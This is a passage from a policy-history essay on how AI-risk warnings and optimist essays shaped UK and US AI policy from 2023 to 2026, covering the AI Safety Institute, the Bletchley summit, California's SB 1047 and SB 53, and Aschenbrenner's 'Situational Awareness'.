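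By June the same money had a different purpose. The UK government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, put safety research first. Hogarth went further in a call for recruits, reproduced in the forum post *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*, where he wrote "We have £100m to spend on AI safety". If the two texts changed anything in Whitehall that spring, it was most likely the purpose of this money.

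The essay may well have brought Hogarth to ministers' attention, but the dates alone don't prove it. He was also a prominent investor who had co-written a widely read annual report on AI since 2018. Matt Clifford, another technology investor, was advising the prime minister on the taskforce while the government looked for a chair, so personal contacts could explain the choice equally well. The government hired Hogarth but did not adopt his plan. It did not build the Island, ban any research or restrict access to chips.

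### The Downing Street meeting of 24 May

The most direct testimony that the statement influenced Sunak comes from two people with knowledge of his meeting with Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. They told TIME, for its 2025 article *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety*, that Sunak surprised the three men by asking why they had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He then invited them to the summit and persuaded them to let the taskforce test their models before release.

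This account has a problem with dates, because the meeting took place six days before the Center for AI Safety released the statement. Sunak could have known about it in advance, since Roose reported that it first circulated privately among a few experts, including Hinton, and then inside the major laboratories. It is also possible that the two sources, who spoke more than a year later, merged this conversation with a later one. If they remembered correctly, the statement influenced the prime minister before it was public, and the three names on it impressed him.

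The official record from the day, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists "existential threats" among the risks discussed and describes the taskforce as advancing approaches to AI safety that would inform international work, but it does not mention the statement. Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges 'Existential' Risk Of AI* reported that Sunak had never before acknowledged such a threat in public. So his change of tone came after Hogarth's essay and the pause letter but before the statement was published.

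When the statement came out, Sunak shared it and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". In interviews at the time, he cited the previous week's meeting as evidence that he was already acting, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) reported that policymakers were "in a state of panic" when he announced the summit in June, and linked the panic to the statement. That is a journalist's judgement from October, and ChatGPT could have caused much of the panic.

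### Two leaders quote the statement

Von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read out the statement in her State of the Union address to the European Parliament on 13 September. She then proposed a global panel on AI modelled partly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. Her address shows that the statement had reached the top of the EU, but it is poor evidence of an effect on EU law, since she was asking legislators to finish the AI Act, which they were already negotiating.

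Sunak's use of the sentence is better evidence because he cited it as a reason for a measure when he announced that measure, which is rare in this field. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* on 26 October, Sunak (2023) quoted the sentence and said that when so many of the technology's biggest developers warned of such risks, leaders had a responsibility "to take them seriously, and to act". He then announced the AI Safety Institute and described the coming summit as part of the same response.

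Sunak's use of the quotation is still not conclusive evidence that the statement shaped his policy. He was justifying that policy to an audience, and politicians pick quotations that persuade. The summit had already been in preparation for more than four months, and the institute was a new form of the taskforce. He also distanced himself from the more alarming reading of the statement, calling loss of control an unlikely and extreme case that nobody needed to lose sleep over. He declined to "rush to regulate", arguing that governments could not write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand.

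Other people who worked on the programme gave different reasons. The minister's foreword to the institute's founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), opens by calling the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment". A week after the summit, Clifford, who had represented Sunak in the preparations, explained its timing to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. According to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he said that companies would soon release models costing 10 to 100 times as much to train as GPT-4, and that nobody, including the companies, could predict what those models would be able to do. In a later interview with ChinaTalk, he credited much of what happened in 2023 to Sunak's own belief that time to act was limited. New Statesman (2026) reported that Hassabis also briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI was an existential threat.

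Most plausibly, Sunak's government wanted a leading role in AI before either text appeared, and ChatGPT and conversations with company leaders made safety an attractive way to get one. The statement then made it respectable for a prime minister to talk about extinction. It probably strengthened the case for the summit and the institute, but no available document shows that Sunak would have abandoned either without it.

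### What governments agreed at Bletchley Park

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. TechRepublic's *UK AI Safety Summit* quotes a passage on the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The signatories did not use the word "extinction". They agreed to commission a scientific report inspired by the IPCC and chaired by Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement and was already on the taskforce's advisory board. Giving official positions to people who had issued warnings may have mattered more in the long run than any quotation in a speech.

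On the second day, nine companies agreed to work with the G7 governments and a few allies on testing new models before release. China was not part of the agreement. Clifford told the MPs that the declaration created no formal obligations, and that a company could in theory "renege and walk away" from the testing agreement the next day.

Negotiations over access had already shown how little leverage Britain had. According to TIME, the government asked the laboratories for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The laboratories refused to hand over the weights, their most valuable property. Officials dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake. Clifford, however, told the committee that Britain was not asking for the weights "at this stage" because the tests did not need them. Both accounts may be accurate, since officials had by then found that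 they could run most of their tests through a chat interface.

### Distant risks and large companies

On the eve of the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, sent Sunak an open letter calling the event a missed opportunity. They argued that the organisers had sidelined the communities and workers most affected by AI while privileging a few large companies. They wanted attention to current harms, such as people being fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled.

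Others objected to who was giving the advice. Byline Times (2023) drew attention to taskforce members' links with the AI industry and with effective altruism, a movement in which many people treat extinction from AI as a leading priority. One of its examples was the researcher Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI until 2021 and whose research centre was a partner of the taskforce. Hogarth dealt with his own conflict of interest by selling his Anthropic shares after he joined, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was approaching $900 billion by May 2026, so the sale cost him a great deal. ACOBA's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025) records that Sunak sought official clearance that year for a paid post as a senior adviser to Anthropic. This doesn't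 help the case that government and industry kept their distance, though it doesn't show that he favoured the company in 2023.

Clifford and Emran Mian, the senior civil servant responsible, answered the critics before the same committee. Clifford rejected the division between short-term and long-term risks because he expected much more powerful models within a year. He said the agenda had included bias, election interference and misinformation. At the summit, researchers from the new institute demonstrated that a model gave less ambitious advice to a user who seemed to be working class. Mian called the split between civil society and technical organisations "massively oversold" and pointed to the published list of civil society groups that had attended.

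The reply is convincing about the agenda but not about the balance of power. Clifford himself said that the summit had concentrated on catastrophic risk, and that governments still disagreed about whether bias and unequal economic effects counted as safety issues. The sessions where companies made commitments had a separate, much shorter guest list. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* accepted that concerns about the dominance of great powers and rich companies were legitimate, but still judged the summit a very good idea and well executed.

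In February 2025 the government, by then under Labour, renamed the body the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This gave the critics some further support, because the institute's job no longer included a topic that the organisers had cited in their own defence.

### What lasted

The institute, known as AISI, outlived the government that founded it, much as Downs would have predicted for an agency created at the height of public interest. TIME reported that by January 2025 it had tested 16 models, including at least three unreleased frontier models, and had around ten times the budget of its American counterpart. AISI now also studies testing methods, and in mid-2026 it published work showing that ordinary evaluations can mismeasure AI agents because they cap the computing power an agent may use.

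The institute's powers have grown much less than its expertise. The Star reported in May 2026 that it has no regulatory authority, and its researchers do not learn how companies train their models. The institute often keeps its findings private, so outsiders can seldom tell whether a company fixed a problem the institute found.

The summits changed more. Clifford had told MPs that South Korea and France had agreed to host the next two as AI safety summits. But France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and devoted much of it to investment and adoption. Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration.

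Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models, and the King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's legislative plans, repeated the commitment in vaguer terms. Ministers have not introduced a bill. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, a December 2026 article in Business Quarter, reported that Andy Burnham, the current prime minister, wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British law, although a parliamentary committee had called for one in September.

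Burnham set out those principles on 30 November 2026 in evidence to the Liaison Committee, the MPs who chair the Commons' select committees. He warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and described this as a "dangerous tipping point". Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact". As the UK government's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out, the compact would have four parts:

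- AI does what people want, and they can detect failures and step in.
- Developers disclose what they know about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Hogarth's essay had ended with the same fear, that somebody would find a way to cut people out of the process of improving AI. The resemblance is not evidence that Burnham had read it. He attributed his warning to recent conversations with the institute and the heads of AI laboratories, and he asked the institute to publish the letter in which it had briefed him. A widely shared resignation thread in September may also have influenced him. But the institute's letter is the kind of document researchers look for in process tracing, and the institute itself grew out of the events of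 2023.

Burnham's method also resembled Sunak's. He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier, as Sunak had met them in May 2023. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation. The institute is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Until Parliament passes a law, British ministers will still need the companies' consent to test their models.

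## Optimist essays and the political reaction against AI warnings, 2023 to 2025

On 6 June 2023, a week after the extinction statement, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "Why AI will save the world", a 7,000-word reply to people warning about AI. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), invests in AI companies. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (Shin, 2023) reports that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, so he meant from the start to influence policy. Over the next two and a half years, American politicians blocked or reversed several measures that campaigners on AI risk had supported, often using arguments like his.

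### Andreessen's two essays

Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, began with the finding that more intelligent people tend to do better in almost every area of life. He credited human intelligence with producing modern science, medicine and living standards, and argued that AI could increase everyone's intelligence. He predicted that every child would have an AI tutor, and every scientist, doctor and political leader an AI assistant. He also expected productivity and wages to rise, science to speed up, and wars to kill fewer people because commanders would make better decisions.

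He then answered five fears. He called the idea that AI would decide to kill everyone a "category error" because AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and has no goals of its own. Attempts to stop AI from producing harmful content, he argued, would lead to censorship. He did not expect machines to cause mass unemployment, because they lower prices, and customers can spend the savings on other things, which creates new work. He also thought AI would not make inequality ruinous, because the owners of a technology earn most by selling it to as many people as possible. He accepted only the fifth fear, that AI would help bad people do bad things, but thought existing criminal law and AI-based defences could deal with it.

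Andreessen worried most that China would come to dominate AI. He wanted companies of every size to build AI as fast as they could, and no regulatory barriers to open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. He also wanted governments to work with companies to defend against misuse and to beat China.

In October, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) set out these views as a creed. Andreessen wrote that more technology could solve any material problem, and that a six-decade campaign to demoralise society had used names such as "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety". He argued that slowing AI down would cause deaths, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

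Andreessen's manifesto spread widely on social media, but Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that he went too far near the end. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) objected that he ignored or belittled evidence that technologies had caused social and economic harm.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Politicians later repeated Andreessen's argument about who profits from fear more often than any of his others. He took it from economists, who had used Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s, to illustrate a recurring pattern in reform movements. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely believed alcohol was ruining society, while bootleggers profited by selling illegal drink. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make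 more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source competitors.

He wrote that the bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 banking reform, after which the biggest American banks grew even bigger. A month later, Fortune (2023) quoted him saying that big companies "basically want a government-protected cartel".

Some evidence supported Andreessen's theory in 2023. In May, Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked the Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models, and a large company can afford a licence more easily than a small one. But Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed a strict bill that California legislators proposed in 2024, which exempted small developers, whereas the theory predicts that leading companies would welcome a strict law. Anthropic fits the theory better, because it asked for amendments and then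 said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Andreessen also wrote that anyone who earns a salary or a grant by spreading panic about AI is probably a bootlegger. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated the essay, pointed out that Andreessen himself gets richer the more AI succeeds. A financial motive is a good reason to check a claim carefully, but it doesn't make the claim false. Andreessen seems to have accepted this, since he said both groups' arguments deserved consideration on their merits.

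### How much evidence the promises had

Andreessen complained that the alarmists had no testable hypothesis. This was a fair objection, but it also applied to many of his own predictions. He promised that each child's tutor would be "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate", and supported his claims about AI's empathy with news reports on therapy chatbots and on a comparison of chatbots' and doctors' answers to patients. Those reports were some evidence about the tone of chatbots' replies, but not that children would learn more. Jacobs also noticed that Andreessen called AI compassionate when he described its benefits, but mere code with no wants when he discussed its dangers.

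The general argument from intelligence also had a gap, because studies showing that more intelligent people live better lives do not show that using an intelligent program will improve a person's life.

On employment, he had a good historical case, since two centuries of mechanisation had not produced permanent mass unemployment. But his conclusion that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will" went beyond his evidence, because no earlier machine could do most intellectual work. He did consider what would happen if AI replaced all human labour, and predicted a "material utopia" from economic reasoning alone.

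Marc Andreessen's reply to the fear of extinction was weak. A chess program is not alive and did not evolve, yet it reliably beats people who are trying to win. The dispute is over whether a much more capable system could similarly act against people's interests, and comparing AI to a toaster does not settle it. His most overstated claim was the manifesto's charge that holding back AI that could prevent deaths is a form of murder. He did not estimate how many lives faster AI would save, or how many a delay might save by preventing accidents and misuse. The charge was no better supported than Eliezer Yudkowsky's statement that extinction was the obvious result of building superintelligence.

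Some of his forecasts have held up well, for roughly the reasons he gave. Companies still offer capable chatbots for free, and AI has greatly extended what researchers can do. Neither forecast depends on AI being harmless.

### The fight over California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, released an outline of an AI safety bill in September 2023 and introduced it as Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to test these models for catastrophic dangers before release and be able to shut down any copies they still controlled.

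The bill's co-sponsors, the organisations that formally backed it, included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, according to a press release from the California State Senate. The fund was the political arm of the group that had published the extinction statement. This is evidence of ordinary lobbying by the statement's organisers, but it doesn't show that the statement itself persuaded legislators.

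The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May (Fortune, 2024), and opposition then grew quickly. Google wrote that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Meta also objected, as did more than 130 start-up founders in a letter with Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups.

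Some opponents of the bill made overstated claims of their own. Y Combinator claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of their software. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, answered that perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an honest mistake would not count. a16z (2024) accepted that he was "generally correct" about this, but argued that executives would have to swear to vague judgements about risk and would list every conceivable danger to protect themselves. The firm also claimed that even early-stage start-ups routinely spent more than $100 million on training. Its evidence was that several had raised that much from investors, not that they had spent it on one model.

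Supporters answered with two letters. On 7 August Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill the "bare minimum" and rejected the charge that it rested on science fiction. They admitted the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but predicted that weakening the bill would look like a mistake within a year, once more capable models arrived. This forecast gained some support in May 2025, when Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. The professors also argued that companies should not mind being accountable for imaginary risks. This argument was weaker, because compliance costs money whether or not the danger is real.

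Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that in September employees of leading AI companies signed a statement that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks". Eight trade associations and policy groups had already told the governor, in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), that the harms were "entirely theoretical". The groups were right about the past, since nobody had yet used AI to cause mass casualties. But they also quoted a claim that language models pose no existential threat because they cannot learn new skills independently. This does not answer the concern about weapons, since a person could misuse a model that cannot learn new skills on its own.

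Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill regulated models by size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give people a false sense of security, while large models would face strict rules even for basic functions. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also explicitly disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, so the message is poor evidence that he had stopped believing the warnings.

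Brice (2024), in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*, credited the firm with a "winning crusade" against the bill. Newsom opened his message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He used some of the opponents' arguments but did not mention a16z or any of the letters, so the firm's influence on him is plausible though unproven.

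### The repeal of Biden's order

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government. At a rally in Iowa that December, Donald Trump promised to cancel it and to "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens", according to The Washington Times (2024). Republicans put the pledge in their July 2024 platform and said that Biden's order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI (quoted in R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*).

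Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, *Executive Order 14179* (2025) set a new aim of developing AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Fortune (2025) linked this aim to Elon Musk's complaints about "woke AI".

None of these statements objected to predictions of extinction. Andreessen had warned of "thought police" six months before the Iowa rally and could have influenced the pledge. But his essay drew on a complaint conservatives already had about social media companies. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at R Street, a free-market research institute, instead called the pledge a backlash against Biden's attempt to make AI law by decree.

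### "AI's Sputnik moment"

On the day Trump revoked the order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free model that competed with the best American ones at a lower cost. On 26 January, Andreessen posted that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment" (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'*). He was comparing it to the Soviet satellite whose launch shocked Americans in 1957.

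Politicians adopted the phrase "Sputnik moment" within a day. On Monday Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, told the chamber that the announcement was "precisely why" he had made AI a top priority in the previous Congress (Schumer, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). He also posted that Congress needed to invest in AI, according to The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI Arms Race With China* (2025). Thierer, who had explained the Republican pledge, later told a House committee that his "worst fears came true when that AI Sputnik moment happened" (Thierer, 2025). Another witness used the phrase as a question (Fist, 2025). Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, was not alarmed and insisted that the United States was on the right track, according to Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill*.

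Officials mostly used the episode to support policies they already favoured. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's adviser on AI, said DeepSeek's R1 proved that Trump had been right to repeal Biden's order, because China had not imposed similar restrictions on its own companies. But Meyer (2025) pointed out in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* that China had recently adopted extensive AI safety rules.

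Trump had also repealed the order, signed its replacement and announced Stargate, a $500 billion private plan for data centres, before Andreessen's post, so the post could not have caused any of these actions. It gave politicians a memorable name for the event, though a British minister had already used that name for the release of ChatGPT.

The Sputnik comparison overstated China's position in AI, but it was more accurate as a prediction of how Washington would react. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite, whereas DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. DeepSeek's claim to have trained R1 for less than $6 million also left out the cost of earlier research and experiments.

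### Vance and Sacks against the "doomers"

Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. He promised to keep American AI free of ideological bias and warned other governments about partnerships with authoritarian regimes. He also said that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, people should question whether the regulation would benefit the public or the company.

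That last point is nearly the same as Andreessen's argument about bootleggers. Vance, who had worked in venture capital, had already made it at a Senate hearing in July 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that month that Silicon Valley figures who opposed regulation had influenced his views. He likely learned the argument from these circles, though not necessarily from Andreessen's essay.

Sacks went further in August 2025, declaring the "doomer" predictions wrong two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, which many users found disappointing. He said the doomers had expected one model to improve itself rapidly and leave the others behind, but the leading companies' models were performing about equally well. He had a point that no model had pulled far ahead. But a single product launch could not refute forecasts about later years, and the fact that several companies had similar models did not show that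 the models were safe. The much more capable models of 2026 have made his verdict look premature.

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators and blamed it for a wave of state AI laws. He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, about his own fear of the technology. Anthropic had endorsed a California AI bill the month before, but the bill's main duties applied only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so it was unlikely to keep start-ups out of the market.

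### Two states pass laws, and Washington responds

That bill was SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after his veto. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. After the veto, Newsom had asked a group of academics, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, how the state should regulate frontier AI. Wiener, who wrote both bills, revised SB 53 to follow their recommendations on transparency.

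The alarm texts affected SB 53 mainly through SB 1047, the earlier bill that the governor vetoed. In his July 2024 letter defending SB 1047, Wiener cited warnings by Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and the organisers of the extinction statement helped promote the bill. For SB 53, he could rely on a report that the governor had requested. SB 53 was weaker than SB 1047, but the report it followed might not have existed without the earlier bill.

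Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's RAISE Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, supported the act, but their support doesn't show that the statement changed any legislator's mind.

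Republicans in Congress had tried to prevent such laws with a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The Senate removed it from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week later.

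In August 2025 a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in pledges, to support candidates in the 2026 elections who favoured lighter regulation. It chose Bores, who was running for Congress, as the first candidate to oppose.

### Money, China and overstated warnings

Companies and investors with a commercial interest organised much of the opposition. In its letter about SB 1047, a16z disclosed that it managed investments in nearly 100 AI companies, and the large developers that fought the bill would have had to pay for the tests. Investors also gained access to the White House. Sacks came from venture capital, and Sriram Krishnan, another of Trump's AI advisers, had been a partner at a16z. Still, the industry failed to keep the moratorium in the budget bill or to stop the laws in California and New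 York.

Rivalry with China was part of the argument well before DeepSeek's success. Andreessen had made it the climax of his first essay, and in August 2024 a16z wrote that it was "the worst time" for new burdens because Chinese companies were catching up fast. Trump's December 2025 order also described AI as a race with adversaries. The concern was real, but the administration acted on it inconsistently. Three days before signing that order, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, one of its more powerful chips. Sacks and others argued that such sales would keep China dependent on American technology. But if the race with China had been the administration's main reason for opposing state laws, it would have had at least as strong a reason to withhold the chips. The race also does little to explain Newsom's veto message, which did not mention China.

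The best evidence that overstated warnings provoked a reaction comes from two California Democrats. Zoe Lofgren, who represents part of Silicon Valley, told Wiener in a letter that SB 1047 was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored proven harms such as discrimination and misinformation (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also argued that nobody had yet developed the standard tests the bill relied on. Twelve days later, in arguing against the bill, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) dismissed a report of "sparks of artificial general intelligence" in language models. The report was a Microsoft paper, a weak source that the pause letter had cited 17 months earlier.

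Lofgren and Eshoo overstated their case when they wrote that statistical analysis had "debunked" the report. According to the analysis they cited, the way researchers scored the tests could make gains in ability appear sudden. It did not show that the models lacked the abilities. The two lawmakers also worried about California's economy and America's lead over China, so their letter supports all three explanations of the reaction.

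Dario Amodei of Anthropic, writing in January 2026, also blamed part of the backlash on sensational "doomerism" in 2023 and 2024. But Republicans repealed Biden's order citing free speech and innovation, and Sacks made the doomers' failed predictions a central theme only after GPT-5 was released. Overstated warnings therefore probably did more harm among Democrats who might have supported SB 1047 than among Republicans, who had other reasons to oppose regulation.

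## "Situational Awareness" (2024) and the idea of a government AI project

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a young researcher on the team that studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* repeats his account that he had asked outside experts for feedback on a safety document and that the company regarded this as leaking. Two months later he published a 165-page series of essays that both raised alarm about AI and hyped it.

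In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by about 2027 and that superintelligence would follow before 2030. He expected the government to take charge of AI companies, whereas Andreessen had wanted it to keep out of their way.

### Counting orders of magnitude

An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a tenfold increase. Two OOMs are a hundredfold increase, because adding OOMs multiplies the increases. Aschenbrenner measured progress in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train a model with the efficiency of the algorithms. An algorithm that needs a tenth of the computation for the same result raises effective compute as much as using ten times as many chips.

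He began with the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Developers used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computing power for GPT-4 as for GPT-2, or about 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), and better algorithms added another 1 to 2, for a total of 4.5 to 6 OOMs. Over the same period, he wrote, the models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. He then projected both trends to the end of 2027.

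| Source of progress | OOMs per year | Four years at that rate | His range for 2023 to 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 0.5 | 2 | 2 to 3 |
| Better algorithms | 0.5 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Total | 1 | 4 (10,000 times) | 3 to 6, with a best guess of about 5 (100,000 times) |

The yearly rates add up to four orders of magnitude over four years, but Aschenbrenner's best guess was five, ten times as much. Most of the gap comes from the length of the period. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, nearly five years before the end of 2027, so one order of magnitude a year gives about 4.8. He also thought spending might grow faster than the trend, with a training cluster costing over $100 billion by the end of 2027.

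The third source of progress was what he called "unhobbling", or removing limitations that keep a model from using abilities it already has. Examples include letting it work through a problem step by step and giving it tools such as a web browser. He had no common unit for these gains, so he treated them as a bonus on top of the total, but they could be large. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had found that tools, supporting software and better training after the initial run raised GPT-4's success on a set of practical tasks from 5% to nearly 40%.

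Aschenbrenner expected the largest gains from giving models longer to think. GPT-4 could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words), which he equated to a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would equal months. In the board game Hex, a researcher had found that a program trained with one order of magnitude (OOM) less computation could make up for it by using about 1.2 OOMs more during play. If language models worked the same way, four OOMs more thinking would be worth about three OOMs of training.

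Aschenbrenner concluded that another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was likely, and that it would turn chatbots into something like remote employees. He used "AGI" to mean a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

Aschenbrenner argued that AI would reach superintelligence through recursive self-improvement. He estimated that the chips available in 2027 could produce about a trillion tokens an hour. A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute produces 6,000 an hour, so the chips could do the thinking of roughly 170 million people. He rounded this up to 200 million, then set aside half the chips for experiments, which left 100 million automated researchers. He assumed that they would speed up algorithmic progress only tenfold, because they would have to share limited computing power for their experiments. That would still fit a decade of progress, or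 five orders of magnitude, into one year.

### Security, China and "The Project"

Aschenbrenner's most urgent demand was better security at AI laboratories. He wrote that Google DeepMind admitted to being at level 0 on a scale where a laboratory would need level 4 to have a chance against the most capable states. Spies could steal a finished model's weights, but he was more immediately worried about theft of the algorithmic ideas behind the next generation of models. He predicted that unless security improved, key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. He wanted researchers strictly vetted, and data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases. He thought only the government could provide that level of protection.

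He also wanted the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. He argued that Chinese companies could already make adequate chips, and that China had added roughly as much generating capacity in the previous decade as the United States had in total. He urged America to build its largest data centres at home, power them with natural gas if necessary, and exempt them from environmental review. He thought a lead of even a few months might be decisive in a war, and a longer one would let developers slow down to deal with safety problems. Once China saw that it could not win, the United States could offer it a share of the benefits if it limited its own programme.

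Aschenbrenner's last claim was that the US government would be running an AGI project, which he called "The Project", by 2027 or 2028. He presented this mainly as a forecast, although he also argued that no other option was sane. He imagined a joint venture between laboratories, cloud companies and the state, with a relationship like the one between the Pentagon and Boeing, so the project would not have to mean nationalisation. Congress would pay for it, and he suggested that the Senate confirm its leaders, since Congress had not known about the Manhattan Project.

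### The commission's "Manhattan Project-like program"

The essay quickly found prominent readers outside public office. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) described it in June as relying on "lots of speculation and projection" but useful as an account of what senior people in Silicon Valley were discussing. Ivanka Trump recommended it on X in late September, six weeks before her father won the presidential election. A few days later, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson interviewed Aschenbrenner at a seminar, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024).

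On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a proposal that sounded much like The Project. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission called for multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that decides which government orders suppliers must fill first. All 12 commissioners approved the report. Congress has not created the programme.

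Some readers were sure that the essay was responsible. In a forum discussion, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, a commenter in the effective altruism movement, who was outside the commission, gave the opinion that many important people had read the essay and "we contributed to this". *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how China might penetrate a national AI effort, links to the commission's report, Ivanka Trump's post and the essay in the same set of footnotes. This shows that later writers connected the three, but not that one led to another.

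The recommendation cites no source. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed it, explained his reasons in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) without mentioning Aschenbrenner. He had told his colleagues to assume that China might surprise them at any time and not to count on intelligence agencies for a warning. He also pointed out that the Manhattan Project and the space race had relied on contracts with industry. Aschenbrenner had made similar points, but a specialist in national security could have reached them independently.

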